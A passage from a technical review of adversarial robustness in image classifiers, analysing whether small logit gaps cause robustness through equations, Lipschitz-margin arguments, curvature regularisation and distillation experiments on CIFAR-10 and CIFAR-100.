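The result is their equation 10. Let $G_c$ be the logit gap on correctly classified images, $G_m$ the gap on misclassified ones, $e$ the share of training images that are misclassified, and $N$ the number of classes. Let $H_m = g - \psi$ be the correct class's lead over the remaining classes on a misclassified image. The attack changes the gap on a correctly classified image by

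$$\delta G_c = -\Big[(1-e)\,\Omega_c\, G_c^2 + e\,\Omega_m\, G_m^2\Big] - 2\,\frac{N-2}{N-1}\, e\,\Omega_m\, G_m H_m.$$

The coefficients $\Omega_c$ and $\Omega_m$ are positive, grow with the size of the perturbation and otherwise depend only on the training images. For example, in a network with no training errors and an $\Omega_c$ of 0.05, a gap of 2 shrinks by 0.2 (10%), a gap of 10 shrinks by 5 (50%), and a gap of 20 shrinks to zero.

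Seguin and colleagues predict from the equation that attacks narrow the gaps on correctly classified images, and narrow large gaps far more than small ones. They also predict that a network with almost no training errors will not be robust if training on unmodified images leaves it with large gaps. In their account, training errors can even help, because the amount lost is an average over the training set. Misclassified images with small gaps should lower that average and "shield" the network from large adversarial perturbations.

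If the derivation held, it would supply the mechanism the conjecture lacks. It would also explain why adversarially trained networks, which make many errors on their training images in early epochs, have small gaps and are robust.

### Multiplying all the logits by a constant

Rescaling the logits is a simple test of this view, since it doesn't change the adversarial examples. If we multiply the logits by 3, a perturbation that took 0.5 off a gap of 2 now takes 1.5 off a gap of 6, which is a quarter of the gap in both cases. But the loss in equation 10 becomes nine times as large. The table compares the two cases for an invented network.

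| Logits | Logit gap | True first-order loss | Loss by the quadratic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| As computed | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Times 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Times 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

Multiplying the logits by 5 or dividing them by 10 has no effect on robustness, yet under the quadratic law the first change would make the attack succeed and the second would make the network almost immune.

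The error comes from the factor that keeps the attack at a fixed length. If $J$ is the Jacobian and $\nabla_z L$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, the step changes the logits by

$$\delta z = \epsilon \, \frac{J J^T \nabla_z L}{\|J^T \nabla_z L\|}.$$

The Jacobian appears twice in the numerator and once in the denominator. Tripling the logits triples the Jacobian, which multiplies the numerator by nine and the denominator by three, so the change in the logits triples. The gradient $\nabla_z L$ also changes, because the network becomes more confident. Its size cancels, but its direction can shift a little, which may lead the attacker to a different perturbation. Still, no perturbation of the same length can shrink the gap by more than three times as much as the most damaging one did before.

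Seguin and colleagues include the denominator in their general formula for the attack, as a factor called $\zeta$. But they define the coefficients $\Omega$ using only the training images and a constant from the linear fit, $\lambda_\star$, so $\Omega$ can't reflect changes in $\zeta$. When the logits triple, $\zeta$ must fall to a third of its value, but the images don't change. Neither does $\lambda_\star$ if the fit's limit on the size of the linear map also triples, as it must for the map to reproduce the tripled logits.

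A quadratic law could hold if the attacker moved by $\epsilon$ times the raw gradient, because steeper logits would then produce longer steps. But this compares perturbations of different sizes, whereas robustness concerns perturbations within a set limit.

With the denominator restored, the gap between the surrogate logits on a correctly classified image shrinks by $\epsilon$ times the Euclidean length of the gap's gradient. This length is the counterpart, for this attack, of Shafahi and colleagues' gradient gap. If all the logits grow by the same factor, the gradient does too, so $p = 1$ and small gaps give no advantage. Cubuk and colleagues kept the denominator in their rates $\Gamma_i$, and small gaps give no advantage in their estimate of $\hat\epsilon_j$ either.

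### Large-gap images and training errors

Even as published, the equation doesn't support every prediction. The amount lost comes from a sum over the whole training set, so it is the same for every correctly classified image. The equation can compare a large-gap network with a small-gap one, but it can't show that images with larger gaps are more vulnerable within one network. If every image loses the same amount, those with larger gaps are safer. This agrees with measurements by Ngnawé and colleagues, who found that larger logit gaps tend to go with larger input margins in many robust networks.

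The claim about training errors has a separate problem. In equation 9, from which equation 10 follows, a training image with logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$ contributes to the loss in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\Big[N\sum_i z_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i z_i\Big)^2\Big].$$

With ten classes, a correctly classified image with one logit of 5 and nine of 0 contributes 25, the square of its gap. A misclassified image with logits of 5 for the wrong class, 4.5 for the correct class and 0 for the other eight contributes 40.25, although its gap is only 0.5. Equation 10 gives just 4.25 for the misclassified image because its last term multiplies $H_m$ by the small gap $G_m$. Substituting the surrogate logits into equation 9 gives $\beta - \psi$, the top logit's lead over the remaining classes, in place of $G_m$.

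With this correction, a training error with a small gap can increase the predicted damage. Errors lower the average only if all their logits are close together. For example, logits of 2 and 1.5 with eight zeros contribute 5.6.

Seguin and colleagues also cite an experiment as evidence that training errors matter. They trained student networks to copy an adversarially trained network's outputs, and correcting the errors in those outputs removed nearly all the students' remaining robustness. But they made each correction by swapping the logits of the predicted and correct classes, which doesn't change the size of the gap. So the students lost that robustness even though the gaps in their training targets were as small as before.

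### Surrogate logits that are not minima

The surrogate logits are meant to be stationary points of the loss, where a small change to the free logits does not change the loss to first order. Exact cross-entropy has no such points here, so the solutions exist only because the series was shortened. On a correctly classified image, lowering any of the other logits reduces the exact loss, however low they already are, and on a misclassified image, raising the correct logit towards $\beta$ always reduces it.

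For correctly classified images, even the shortened series fails where the model needs it. If the other logits share a value $f$, its slope is zero when

$$1 + (1-s)f + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s)(1-2s)f^2 = 0,$$

where $s$ is the combined probability of the other classes at $f = 0$. This has no real solution if $s$ is below one third, which for ten classes means whenever $\beta$ exceeds about 2.9. The published formula for $f(\beta)$ nevertheless gives a value close to zero for large $\beta$. Seguin and colleagues did put their surrogates back into the exact loss and found that some give low values. That makes them plausible outputs for a trained network, but many other sets of logits would give low values too.

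The threshold of 3.5 has the same origin. It appears because the series starts from a point where the other logits are zero. The exact loss cannot imply any condition on the maximum logit alone, because adding 10 to all the logits raises $\beta$ by 10 without changing the cross-entropy.

The coincidence with the measured average doesn't help much either. The adversarially trained network's maximum logits have a long right tail, so if their mean is 3.5, more than half are probably below it. Misclassified images are likely to have lower maximum logits, and the model has no solution for images whose maximum logit is below the threshold.

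The condition that the other logits be small is also hard to meet. In the earlier cat photograph example, $\ell^4$ is 961 and $\beta^4$ is 625, even though the network is 85% confident.

### Gradients inferred from logits

The most basic objection is to the estimate of the Jacobian. A linear map from pixels to logits has the same gradients everywhere, while a deep network's gradients vary from image to image. The map also has only 3,072 coefficients per class, one for each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image, with which to match the logits of 45,000 training images. The derivation requires the fit to come arbitrarily close to the surrogate logits, which is generally impossible with so few coefficients.

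More importantly, the map is calculated only from the training images and their surrogate logits, so two networks with the same surrogate logits on the same images get the same Jacobian even if their real gradients differ. The model therefore assumes the link between gaps and gradients that it is supposed to explain.

Late in adversarial training, Seguin and colleagues' networks have gaps on the training images very much like those from standard training. If training errors are also rare by then, equation 10 predicts about the same damage for both networks, yet only the adversarially trained one was robust. The prediction about overfitting applies only to networks trained on unmodified images, but nothing in the equation represents how a network was trained.

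The model therefore doesn't establish that small gaps protect a classifier. Its sound part, the first-order formula for the attack, depends as much on the gradients as on the gaps, and it doesn't specify what determines the gradients. Shafahi and colleagues' conjecture could still be true of real networks if pushing the logits down during training happens to reduce the gradient gap proportionally more than the logit gap. Experiments are needed to test this. Kanai and colleagues ran some and reported that only certain ways of keeping logits small improved robustness, but they still called the reason "an open question".

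## The view that small logits are a by-product of lower sensitivity

A simpler account is that adversarial training makes the logits change more slowly as the pixels change. On this account, the slower change protects the classifier and also produces smaller logits and logit gaps, which add no protection themselves. The explanation does not require that narrowing the gap reduces the gradients, which the model of Seguin and colleagues failed to establish.

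### Confidence and accuracy under attack

Part of the explanation lies in the training loss, as the earlier two-class calculation showed. To extend it to ten classes, suppose a network gives every image the same pattern of logits: $g$ for its first choice and 0 for the other nine classes. The first choice is right with probability $q$, and when it is wrong, the nine others are equally likely to be the answer. Softmax gives the first choice a probability of $e^g/(e^g+9)$ and each of the others $1/(e^g+9)$, so the average cross-entropy loss is

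$$L(g) = -q\log\frac{e^g}{e^g+9} - (1-q)\log\frac{1}{e^g+9} = \log(e^g+9) - qg.$$

Its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dg} = \frac{e^g}{e^g+9} - q,$$

which is the network's confidence minus its accuracy. Widening the gap lowers the loss as long as confidence is below accuracy, and raises it after that. The loss is lowest when the two are equal, at

$$g^* = \ln\frac{9q}{1-q}.$$

| Accuracy | Best gap |
|---|---|
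| 10% (guessing) | 0 |
| 41.5% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 4.4 |
| 99% | 6.8 |
| 99.9% | 9.1 |

These gaps are 2.2 larger than the two-class formula gives for the same accuracy, because nine rivals share the remaining probability.

Adversarial training computes the loss on attacked images, so $q$ is the accuracy under attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Seguin and colleagues classified 41.5% of attacked test images correctly at epoch 40, which corresponds to a best gap of 1.9. The loss depends on accuracy on the attacked training images, which was probably somewhat higher. A standard network soon classifies almost all its training images correctly, and its best gap then exceeds 9.

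This doesn't yet explain the small gaps on unmodified images. If the logits change quickly with the image, an attack can reduce a gap of 20 to 2, which would be consistent with an accuracy just under 50%. The gap on the unmodified image is at most the gap on the attacked image plus the amount the attack removed. For both of those amounts to be small, the logits must also change slowly.

### How large a gap can be near a decision boundary

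Take an image $x$ with predicted class $c$. For any nearby image $x'$, let $G(x')$ be the logit of $c$ minus the largest other logit. At $x$ this is the logit gap, and on the decision boundary it is zero. Suppose $G$ never changes by more than $K$ per unit of distance:

$$|G(x') - G(x'')| \le K\,\|x' - x''\|.$$

The smallest such $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the gap function. If $x^*$ is the nearest point on the boundary, its distance from $x$ is the input margin $d_{\text{in}}(x)$, and

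$$G(x) = G(x) - G(x^*) \le K\, d_{\text{in}}(x).$$

Dividing the inequality by $K$ shows that the input margin is at least $G(x)/K$. The inequality also limits the gap. If $K$ is 40 and the boundary is 0.05 away, the gap can't exceed 2. A gap of 8 at the same distance would require the logits to change at a rate of at least 160 somewhere between the input and the boundary.

Hein and Andriushchenko proved their version by following the straight line from the image to its perturbed copy. Adding up the slopes along the line gives the total change in the gap, which can't exceed the steepest slope times the length of the line. The constant therefore only has to hold near the image. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used one constant $L$ for all the logits together, so that a perturbation $\delta$ moves the logit vector by a Euclidean distance of at most $L\|\delta\|$.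 The difference between two logits then changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|$, since one can fall while the other rises. With a true-class margin $M$, no perturbation shorter than $M/(\sqrt{2}L)$ can change a correct prediction.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also estimated how close real networks come to these limits. In a network trained without any constraint on its sensitivity, the smallest adversarial perturbation that DeepFool found was 1.82 times the margin divided by the steepest slope found near the image, so the margin was roughly half of what the slope and the distance allowed. This estimate is uncertain because their search may have missed steeper slopes and DeepFool may have missed smaller perturbations. Still, it suggests that the limit restricts margins somewhat in practice. The constant they could guarantee was about 40 times the steepest slope they found anywhere, which is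 so loose that the inequality barely restricts gaps.

Researchers still use the relation to certify robustness. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* covers certificates based on global Lipschitz constants, which hold for all inputs, and on local ones. It also includes work on language models and corrects the Lipschitz constant of softmax from 1 to ½, which means the probabilities change at most half as much as the logits.

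Low sensitivity close to the images implies small gaps only if the logits also change slowly across the transitions between classes. Hein and Andriushchenko describe the ideal robust classifier as almost constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. The gap of such a classifier could be 20 on every image, stay there under every allowed perturbation, and fall abruptly to zero in the space between classes. Its local slopes would be tiny, but its $K$, measured all the way to the boundary, would be large.

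At the other extreme is a classifier that gives the same logits for every image. No attack can change its predictions, but they are useless. If the classes are equally common, cross-entropy is lowest when all these logits are equal, so the gaps are zero. Tsuzuku and colleagues train networks by adding $\sqrt{2}cL$ to every incorrect logit before computing the loss, where $c$ is the radius to protect and $L$ measures the network's sensitivity. The correct class therefore needs a lead proportional to $L$. They point out that this training leads to constant functions if $c$ is too large, because no other function can meet the requirement.

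Adversarially trained networks could resemble either extreme. Their small logit gaps suggest that they are smooth across the transitions as well, but this has to be measured.

### Training against larger perturbations

Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, varied the perturbation limit used in adversarial training. They trained ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ten-step PGD and limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. They also trained a wide ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Only the Tiny-ImageNet experiments included a network with standard training. The CIFAR results therefore compare weaker with stronger adversarial training, though the training method is the same throughout.

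As the limit grew, the true-class margins became more concentrated around zero on both CIFAR datasets, for training and test images. More predictions were only just correct or only just wrong. Wen and colleagues show this in histograms but don't give average margins. The table gives their results for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10.

| Training limit | Test accuracy | Training loss | Test loss | Still correct after PGD at 8/255 |
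|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.9% | 0.014 | 0.683 | 58.6% |
| 8/255 | 87.5% | 0.043 | 0.649 | 57.1% |
| 16/255 | 84.9% | 0.105 | 0.650 | 61.3% |

Wen and colleagues attacked only the images that the network had classified correctly. The last column shows their figures multiplied by the test accuracy, which gives a share of all test images. The 58.6% looks too high, since ResNet-110 scored only 51.8% with the same training limit. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-56 figures rise steadily from 18.7% to 25.0% to 29.0%. The attack was ten-step PGD, so AutoAttack would probably give lower numbers throughout.

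The test loss didn't rise, although accuracy fell by four points. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller margins. With two classes, an error by a margin of 10 gives a cross-entropy loss of about 10, but an error by a margin of 1 gives a loss of only 1.3, so a network can make more errors without a higher loss if the errors are less confident. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, the test loss rose from 1.56 with standard training to 1.81 at 16/255, while accuracy fell from 63.4% to 57.4%.

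The margin results fit the cross-entropy argument well. Larger perturbations during training cause more errors on attacked images, which makes the best gap smaller. But the margin results alone don't show that the network became less sensitive, so Wen and colleagues also examined its weights.

Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches the input more in some directions than in others. The matrix's singular values are the stretch factors. Wen and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the singular values in each layer and compared the networks trained at 4/255 and 16/255. On CIFAR-10, the published totals and averages imply that the standard deviation was lower at 16/255 in 41 layers, by an average of 0.116, and higher in 14 layers, by an average of 0.031. On CIFAR-100, it was lower in 39 layers, by an average of 0.096. The published total for the CIFAR-100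 layers where it was higher is probably a misprint, because it is the same as the corresponding CIFAR-10 total and doesn't match the published average.

They conclude that adversarial training makes the network respond more evenly to perturbations in all directions, which prevents sudden changes in its predictions. But an even response can still be a strong one, since a matrix that stretches every direction fivefold has a standard deviation of zero and makes every perturbation five times as large. An attacker benefits most from the directions with the most stretch. If the average stretch stays the same, a smaller spread would usually mean a smaller maximum, but the standard deviations alone aren't enough to confirm that the maximum fell.

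A more direct test measured how much an attack could raise the loss. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the average increase on CIFAR-10 was 0.134 for the network trained at 4/255, 0.101 for the one trained at 8/255 and 0.089 for the one trained at 16/255. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 0.187, 0.156 and 0.136. The standard deviations across images were larger than these averages, but the trend is still informative. The loss responds least to changes in the logits when the network is confidently right, so smaller margins alone would have made the loss on correctly classified images more responsive. Since the loss instead rose less, the logits themselves probably moved less under attack.

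In another experiment, Wen and colleagues adjusted every weight matrix after each epoch to keep its largest singular value below a cap. The table shows the results for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with a training limit of 8/255. The last column is calculated as before.

| Cap on singular values | Test accuracy | Test loss | Still correct after PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 0.649 | 57.1% |
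| 5 | 88.1% | 0.602 | 58.1% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 0.580 | 59.7% |
| 1 | 88.9% | 0.353 | 62.2% |

Tighter caps gave more robust networks. The test loss fell by almost half while accuracy hardly changed, so the errors must have been less confident. This is good evidence for the by-product view, because confidence fell when the researchers reduced the sensitivity. But the differences are small, and Wen and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between repeated runs. With a training limit of 4/255, the network with a cap of 1 scored 52.4%, worse than the 58.6% for the network without a cap, although the 58.6% figure is doubtful.

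Wen and colleagues' own theorem implies that robustness doesn't in itself require small margins. Under strong assumptions, they prove that the true-class margin is at least the input margin multiplied by the layers' smallest singular values and by a factor from the last layer. With the weights fixed, a larger input margin would raise this lower bound. In their experiments the margins shrank, which the theory did not predict, and they accept that the bound may be loose.

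### Flatter loss surfaces

Measurements of curvature, the rate at which a slope changes, give further evidence. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) took a ResNet-18 with standard training on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples. The estimated curvature of the loss around 100 test images fell sharply. Under a limit of 4/255, accuracy rose from 0.2% to 56.9% against twenty-step PGD and from 38.0% to 61.0% against one-step FGSM. The gap between the two attacks shrank from about 38 points to about four because extra steps help an attacker little when the loss rises in nearly a straight line.

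The curvature of the loss depends on the logits in a simple way. Suppose there are two classes and an attack reduces the gap $G$ at a steady rate $s$, so that after a distance $t$ it is $G - st$. The loss is then $\log(1+e^{-(G-st)})$, and its curvature along the attack is

$$s^2\,p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The curvature is highest at the boundary, where $p$ is ½ and the value is $s^2/4$. For the two classifiers invented earlier, with gradient gaps of 800 and 40, the peak values are 160,000 and 400. The loss of the steeper classifier bends 400 times as sharply even though its logits follow a straight line. Much of the measured fall in curvature could therefore come simply from the smaller slopes, and it isn't separate evidence that the logits themselves became straighter.

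Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also proved limits on how small an adversarial perturbation can be. For two classes and a loss that is well approximated by a quadratic near the image, the smallest adversarial perturbation has a Euclidean length of at least

$$\frac{\|\nabla \ell\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu\, c}{\|\nabla \ell\|^2}} - 1\right),$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss, $\nu$ is its largest curvature, and $c$ is how far the loss lies below $\log 2$, its value on the boundary. The limit falls as the gradient or the curvature grows. It rises with $c$, which is larger when the logit gap is larger. So in this analysis too, a smaller gap makes a classifier easier to attack unless something else changes with it.

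Training with CURE tests whether low curvature causes robustness, because it lowers curvature without using adversarial examples. It penalises the difference between the gradient of the loss at an image and the gradient at a nearby point. The networks had standard training first, then 20 epochs of CURE. The table gives accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet |
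|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 43.7% | 45.8% |

The wide ResNet kept 44.5% accuracy under a gradient-free attack, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain its result. The evaluation predates AutoAttack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness by reducing curvature, and that this reduction is "not a mere by-product".

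Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that a less sensitive network is more robust, since CURE achieved most of the effect of adversarial training without any adversarial examples. But low curvature of the loss can't be the whole cause, because dividing all the logits by ten also flattens the loss without changing any decision. The networks trained with CURE must also have gained larger input margins. The researchers did not measure logit gaps, so the experiment doesn't show whether these shrank as a result.

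### Gaps and gradients with a common cause

A defender of small gaps can object that training never lowers the sensitivity first and the gaps afterwards. The same weights determine both, and the loss depends on both at once. With two classes and a steady slope $s$, an attack of size $\epsilon$ leaves a gap of $G - \epsilon s$, and the loss is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(G - \epsilon s)}\big).$$

If the predictions are correct, the gap is the slope times the distance $d$ to the boundary, so $G = sd$ and the loss becomes

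$$\log\big(1 + e^{-s(d-\epsilon)}\big).$$

Increasing $s$ lowers the loss on images whose boundary is beyond the attacker's reach and raises it on the others. Suppose that 80% of the images are 0.051 from the boundary, the other 20% are 0.011 from it, and the attacker can move an image by at most 0.031. The loss is then lowest at $s = \ln 4/0.02 \approx 69$, which gives logit gaps of 3.5 and 0.8. Without an attacker, the network gets every image right and the loss keeps falling as $s$ grows. Similarly, the doctoral thesis *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) develops a theory of how Lipschitz constants change during training, and lists their unbounded growth near convergence among its implications.

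In this example, adversarial training reduces the gaps and the slopes by the same factor, but the distances to the boundary are fixed, so no image becomes more robust. Both reductions come from the classifier's errors under attack. The lower sensitivity is therefore itself a by-product, and it neither protected the classifier nor caused the small gaps.

Real adversarial training does more than this, since it makes networks more robust. Shafahi and colleagues found that it shrank the gradient gap by a larger factor than the logit gap, and only this extra reduction increases the estimated distance to the boundary. The by-product view is therefore most convincing when sensitivity means the slope relative to the logit gap. If it means the slope alone, part of the fall in sensitivity protects the network no more than the fall in the logits does.

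To separate cause from effect, an experiment has to change either the gaps or the slopes while holding the other steady. CURE and the caps on singular values both reduced sensitivity, but the gaps were not measured in either experiment. Kanai and colleagues' SOVR comes closest to a clean test, because it widened the margins without enlarging the gradients. It made the network slightly more robust, as the by-product view predicts, whereas robust accuracy should have fallen if small gaps were themselves protective.

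## The view that robustness depends on image-specific confidences and class rankings

Seguin and colleagues ran experiments in which they trained new networks to reproduce the logits of an adversarially trained network, but first moved some of the logits to different classes. This preserved the maximum logit and the logit gap in each training target, though not necessarily in the new networks' outputs. In two of these experiments, the new networks had almost no robustness.

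Seguin and colleagues conclude that summaries such as the average gap leave out most of what matters for robustness. They think robustness depends on which images a network is confident about and which wrong classes it assigns high probability for each image. They still think small gaps are necessary, but doubt that a simple penalty on the logits could make a network robust.

### Which images a network is confident about

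To compare confidence image by image, Seguin and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images within each class by softmax confidence. Ranking largely removes the difference in logit scale between standard and adversarially trained networks. They then counted the images whose ranks in two networks differed by more than 500 places in a class of 1,000 images.

An average of 11.8% of images were that far apart between a standard and an adversarially trained network, compared with about 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. Two unrelated rankings would put 25% of the images that far apart. The rankings of which images are easy therefore agree to some extent across the two kinds of network, but much less than they do between two adversarially trained networks. Ranking by logits instead of probabilities gave similar results.

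Seguin and colleagues looked at frog images to see where adversarially trained and standard networks disagree. Both were confident about some frogs on white backgrounds and unsure about ambiguous pictures. The adversarially trained network was most confident when the frog's shape stood out clearly. The standard network was also confident about many cluttered pictures, and ranked some frogs on plain backgrounds low.

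They found a similar difference by searching for images whose logit vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as that of a starting image. In the adversarially trained network, the closest matches had similar colours and shapes, and some belonged to other classes. In the standard network, they mostly belonged to the same class but looked quite different. The researchers judged both comparisons by eye, the second from only five starting images, so the results only suggest what the networks respond to. The rank differences are firmer evidence, but they haven't been shown to make a network robust.

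### Which wrong classes a network considers likely

The logits below the maximum also indicate which mistakes a network tends to make. For each class, Seguin and colleagues averaged the logits over all correctly classified images. The wrong classes with the highest averages were also the ones the network most often predicted by mistake, on both unmodified and attacked images. This held for standard and adversarially trained networks, though the adversarially trained ones spread their errors over slightly more classes.

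To compare the rankings of two networks on one image, they used a statistic called average overlap. If $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the sets of the $i$ highest-ranked classes in each network, the average overlap down to rank $k$ is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{i}.$$

Suppose one network's top three classes are cat, dog and frog, in that order, and another's are cat, frog and deer. They share the top class, half of the top two and two thirds of the top three, so their average overlap is 0.72. For two random rankings of ten classes, the expected average over the same three depths is 0.2.

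On CIFAR-10, the class rankings of two adversarially trained networks overlapped much more with each other than either did with a standard network's. Seguin and colleagues then compared each image's ranking with the ranking of a different image from the same class. If a network simply ranked dog second for every cat, this swap would barely change the overlap. But the overlap between adversarially trained networks fell below that between standard ones. The researchers take this as a sign that adversarial training tailors the ranking to the individual image. Part of this drop probably occurs because the adversarially trained networks mislabel about a quarter of the test images, so comparing two different cats often means comparing a correct prediction with an incorrect one.

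On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the rankings of standard networks overlapped more with each other than those of adversarially trained networks did within the top ten classes, but less further down. Accuracy may explain this too, because two networks that both classify an image correctly must rank the same class first, and the standard networks were correct much more often. Swapping images within a class still reduced the overlap more for the adversarially trained networks. The evidence that rankings vary from image to image therefore holds on both datasets, but the claim that adversarially trained networks produce unusually similar rankings does not hold on both.

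### Distillation on unmodified images

These comparisons can't show whether the image-specific differences matter for robustness. Researchers can test this with distillation, by editing a teacher's outputs before a student learns from them.

In ordinary distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's softmax probabilities on the training images. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) asked whether a student would also acquire the teacher's robustness without seeing any attacked images. They tested the students with twenty-step PGD attacks. MobileNetV2 is a small network designed for phones. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs on original and perturbed images.

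| Dataset | Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student | Student's accuracy on unmodified images | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, standard | 0.0% | ResNet-18 | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial | 44.5% | ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 40.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial | 44.5% | MobileNetV2 | 76.9% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, adversarial | 45.8% | MobileNetV2 | 92.5% | 5.5% |
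| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, TRADES | 56.6% | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, adversarial | 28.4% | MobileNetV2 | 25.5% | 1.3% |

With the adversarially trained ResNet-18 as teacher, a student of the same design kept 90% of the teacher's robust accuracy, even though the student had no adversarial training, the usual source of robustness. But this result depended heavily on the teacher. The student of the adversarially trained wide ResNet had little robustness and was eight points more accurate than its teacher on unmodified images, so it had not learned to classify the way its teacher did. One likely reason is that the wide ResNet's outputs on the training images were close to the true labels.

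On CIFAR-100, the student trained only on the teacher's outputs had low accuracy on both unmodified and adversarial images. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the true labels a weight of 5% in the loss, accuracy on unmodified images rose to 75.9%, but robust accuracy fell to 0.02%.

Seguin and colleagues adapted the method. Teacher and student were both ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, and the student minimised the ℓ1 distance between its logits and the teacher's:

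$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big\|z^{\text{student}}_{\theta}(x) - z^{\text{teacher}}(x)\big\|_1,$$

where $x$ is always an unmodified training image. The teacher's logits vary slightly with the other images in the batch and with random crops and flips, so Seguin and colleagues averaged them to get one fixed target per image.

Students trained to match a teacher's logits were more robust than students trained to match its probabilities, by 25 percentage points of robust accuracy for a teacher from epoch 100. The two kinds of target contain almost the same information, because softmax probabilities determine the logits up to a constant added to all of them. A student's robustness therefore depends on how easily training can extract the information in a teacher's outputs, as well as on the information itself.

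### Moving the logits to different classes

The student of the unmodified teacher reached 30.4% robust accuracy, about three quarters of the teacher's 41.5%. Seguin and colleagues then changed the targets in several ways. The table illustrates these changes and lists the three largest logits for the earlier cat photograph, except that the animal is now assumed to be a dog, so the teacher is wrong.

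| Targets | Example | Accuracy on unmodified images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits, unmodified | cat 5, dog 3, frog 1 | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Top value in place, the rest shuffled | cat 5, ship 3, horse 1 | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the teacher's errors corrected | dog 5, ship 3, horse 1 | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial teacher's values in a standard teacher's class order | dog 5, horse 3, cat 1 | 87.9% | 0.00% |

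Every row contains the same ten logits, with a maximum of 5 and a gap of 2, so the softmax probabilities are also the same when sorted by size.

Shuffling all the values below the maximum lowered the student's robust accuracy by 17 points. This is the best evidence that class rankings matter, because the shuffle left the teacher's predictions, errors and confidence unchanged. The spread between the three training runs was about two points, far too small to explain the drop.

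Shuffling a target removes information but also adds false information, such as that a dog resembles a ship. Seguin and colleagues therefore tried replacing the lower logits with their average. In the example, the nine values below 5 would all become about −0.56. This removes the ranking without adding a false one, but it widens the gap from 2 to about 5.6. The results were similar, so neither the false rankings nor the wider gaps seem to be the whole explanation.

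Keeping more of the teacher's values in place restored robustness gradually. With the top three in place, the student had almost 80% of the full effect, or roughly 24% robust accuracy. With the top seven in place, it had about 99% of the full effect. The order of the last three classes made practically no difference.

Shuffling also removes much of the benefit of ordinary distillation, which aims for accuracy on unmodified images. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) shuffled all the teacher's outputs except the top one. On CIFAR-100, distillation without shuffling lowered the test error of four students by about one percentage point on average, and distillation with shuffling lowered it by about 0.4 points. The shuffled outputs thus kept 38% of the benefit, close to the 44% of robust accuracy that survives shuffling in the experiment of Seguin and colleagues.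 But ordinary students are accurate even without the ranking, whereas almost all the robustness of Seguin and colleagues' students has to come from the teacher.

### The role of the teacher's mistakes

The student with only the top values in place still had a robust accuracy of 13.3%. It might have learned this robustness from the teacher's confidence on each image, or from the 19.6% of training images that the teacher got wrong. To find out which, Seguin and colleagues corrected the teacher's errors as before, by swapping the logits of the predicted and correct classes, and robust accuracy fell to 0.1%.

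The corrected targets still give every image its own maximum logit from the adversarially trained teacher, but the student trained on them was not robust, so the teacher's pattern of confidence is not enough to make a student robust. Seguin and colleagues conclude that learning robustness this way requires "specific sample-wise confidences" as well as the right class orderings. Their own evidence counts against the first requirement, because the confidences alone contributed almost nothing.

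It is still unclear whether the confidences are needed in combination with the rankings. A direct test would keep the adversarially trained teacher's class order on each image but take the confidence values from another image or from a standard teacher. Seguin and colleagues don't report such a test.

The teacher's mistakes may help the student because they are unlikely to be random. The teacher probably calls a dog a cat when the features it relies on, such as shape and colour, look more like a cat's. A student would then fit the target better by using those features than by using fragile details to recognise the true class. When every label is correct, this pressure disappears, and the student can use any detail that predicts the label, including those an attacker can easily change. The rise in accuracy on unmodified images from 77.6% to 92.1% fits this explanation, though Seguin and colleagues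 didn't test it directly.

### Small gaps without robustness

The last row of the table matters most for the dispute over gaps. To make the hybrid targets in this row, Seguin and colleagues used a standard network to rank the classes for each image, then assigned the adversarially trained teacher's largest logit to the first class, the second-largest to the second class, and so on. The students correctly classified 87.9% of unmodified test images and none of the attacked ones.

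Any measure that depends only on the sizes of the logits, not on which classes they belong to, is the same for the hybrid targets as for the original ones. This includes the maximum logit, the logit gap, the skew of their distributions and each image's softmax confidence. Training a network towards the right values of these measures for each image is therefore not enough to make it robust. Training on these targets is a stronger test than matching averages over the dataset, since every image had its own target.

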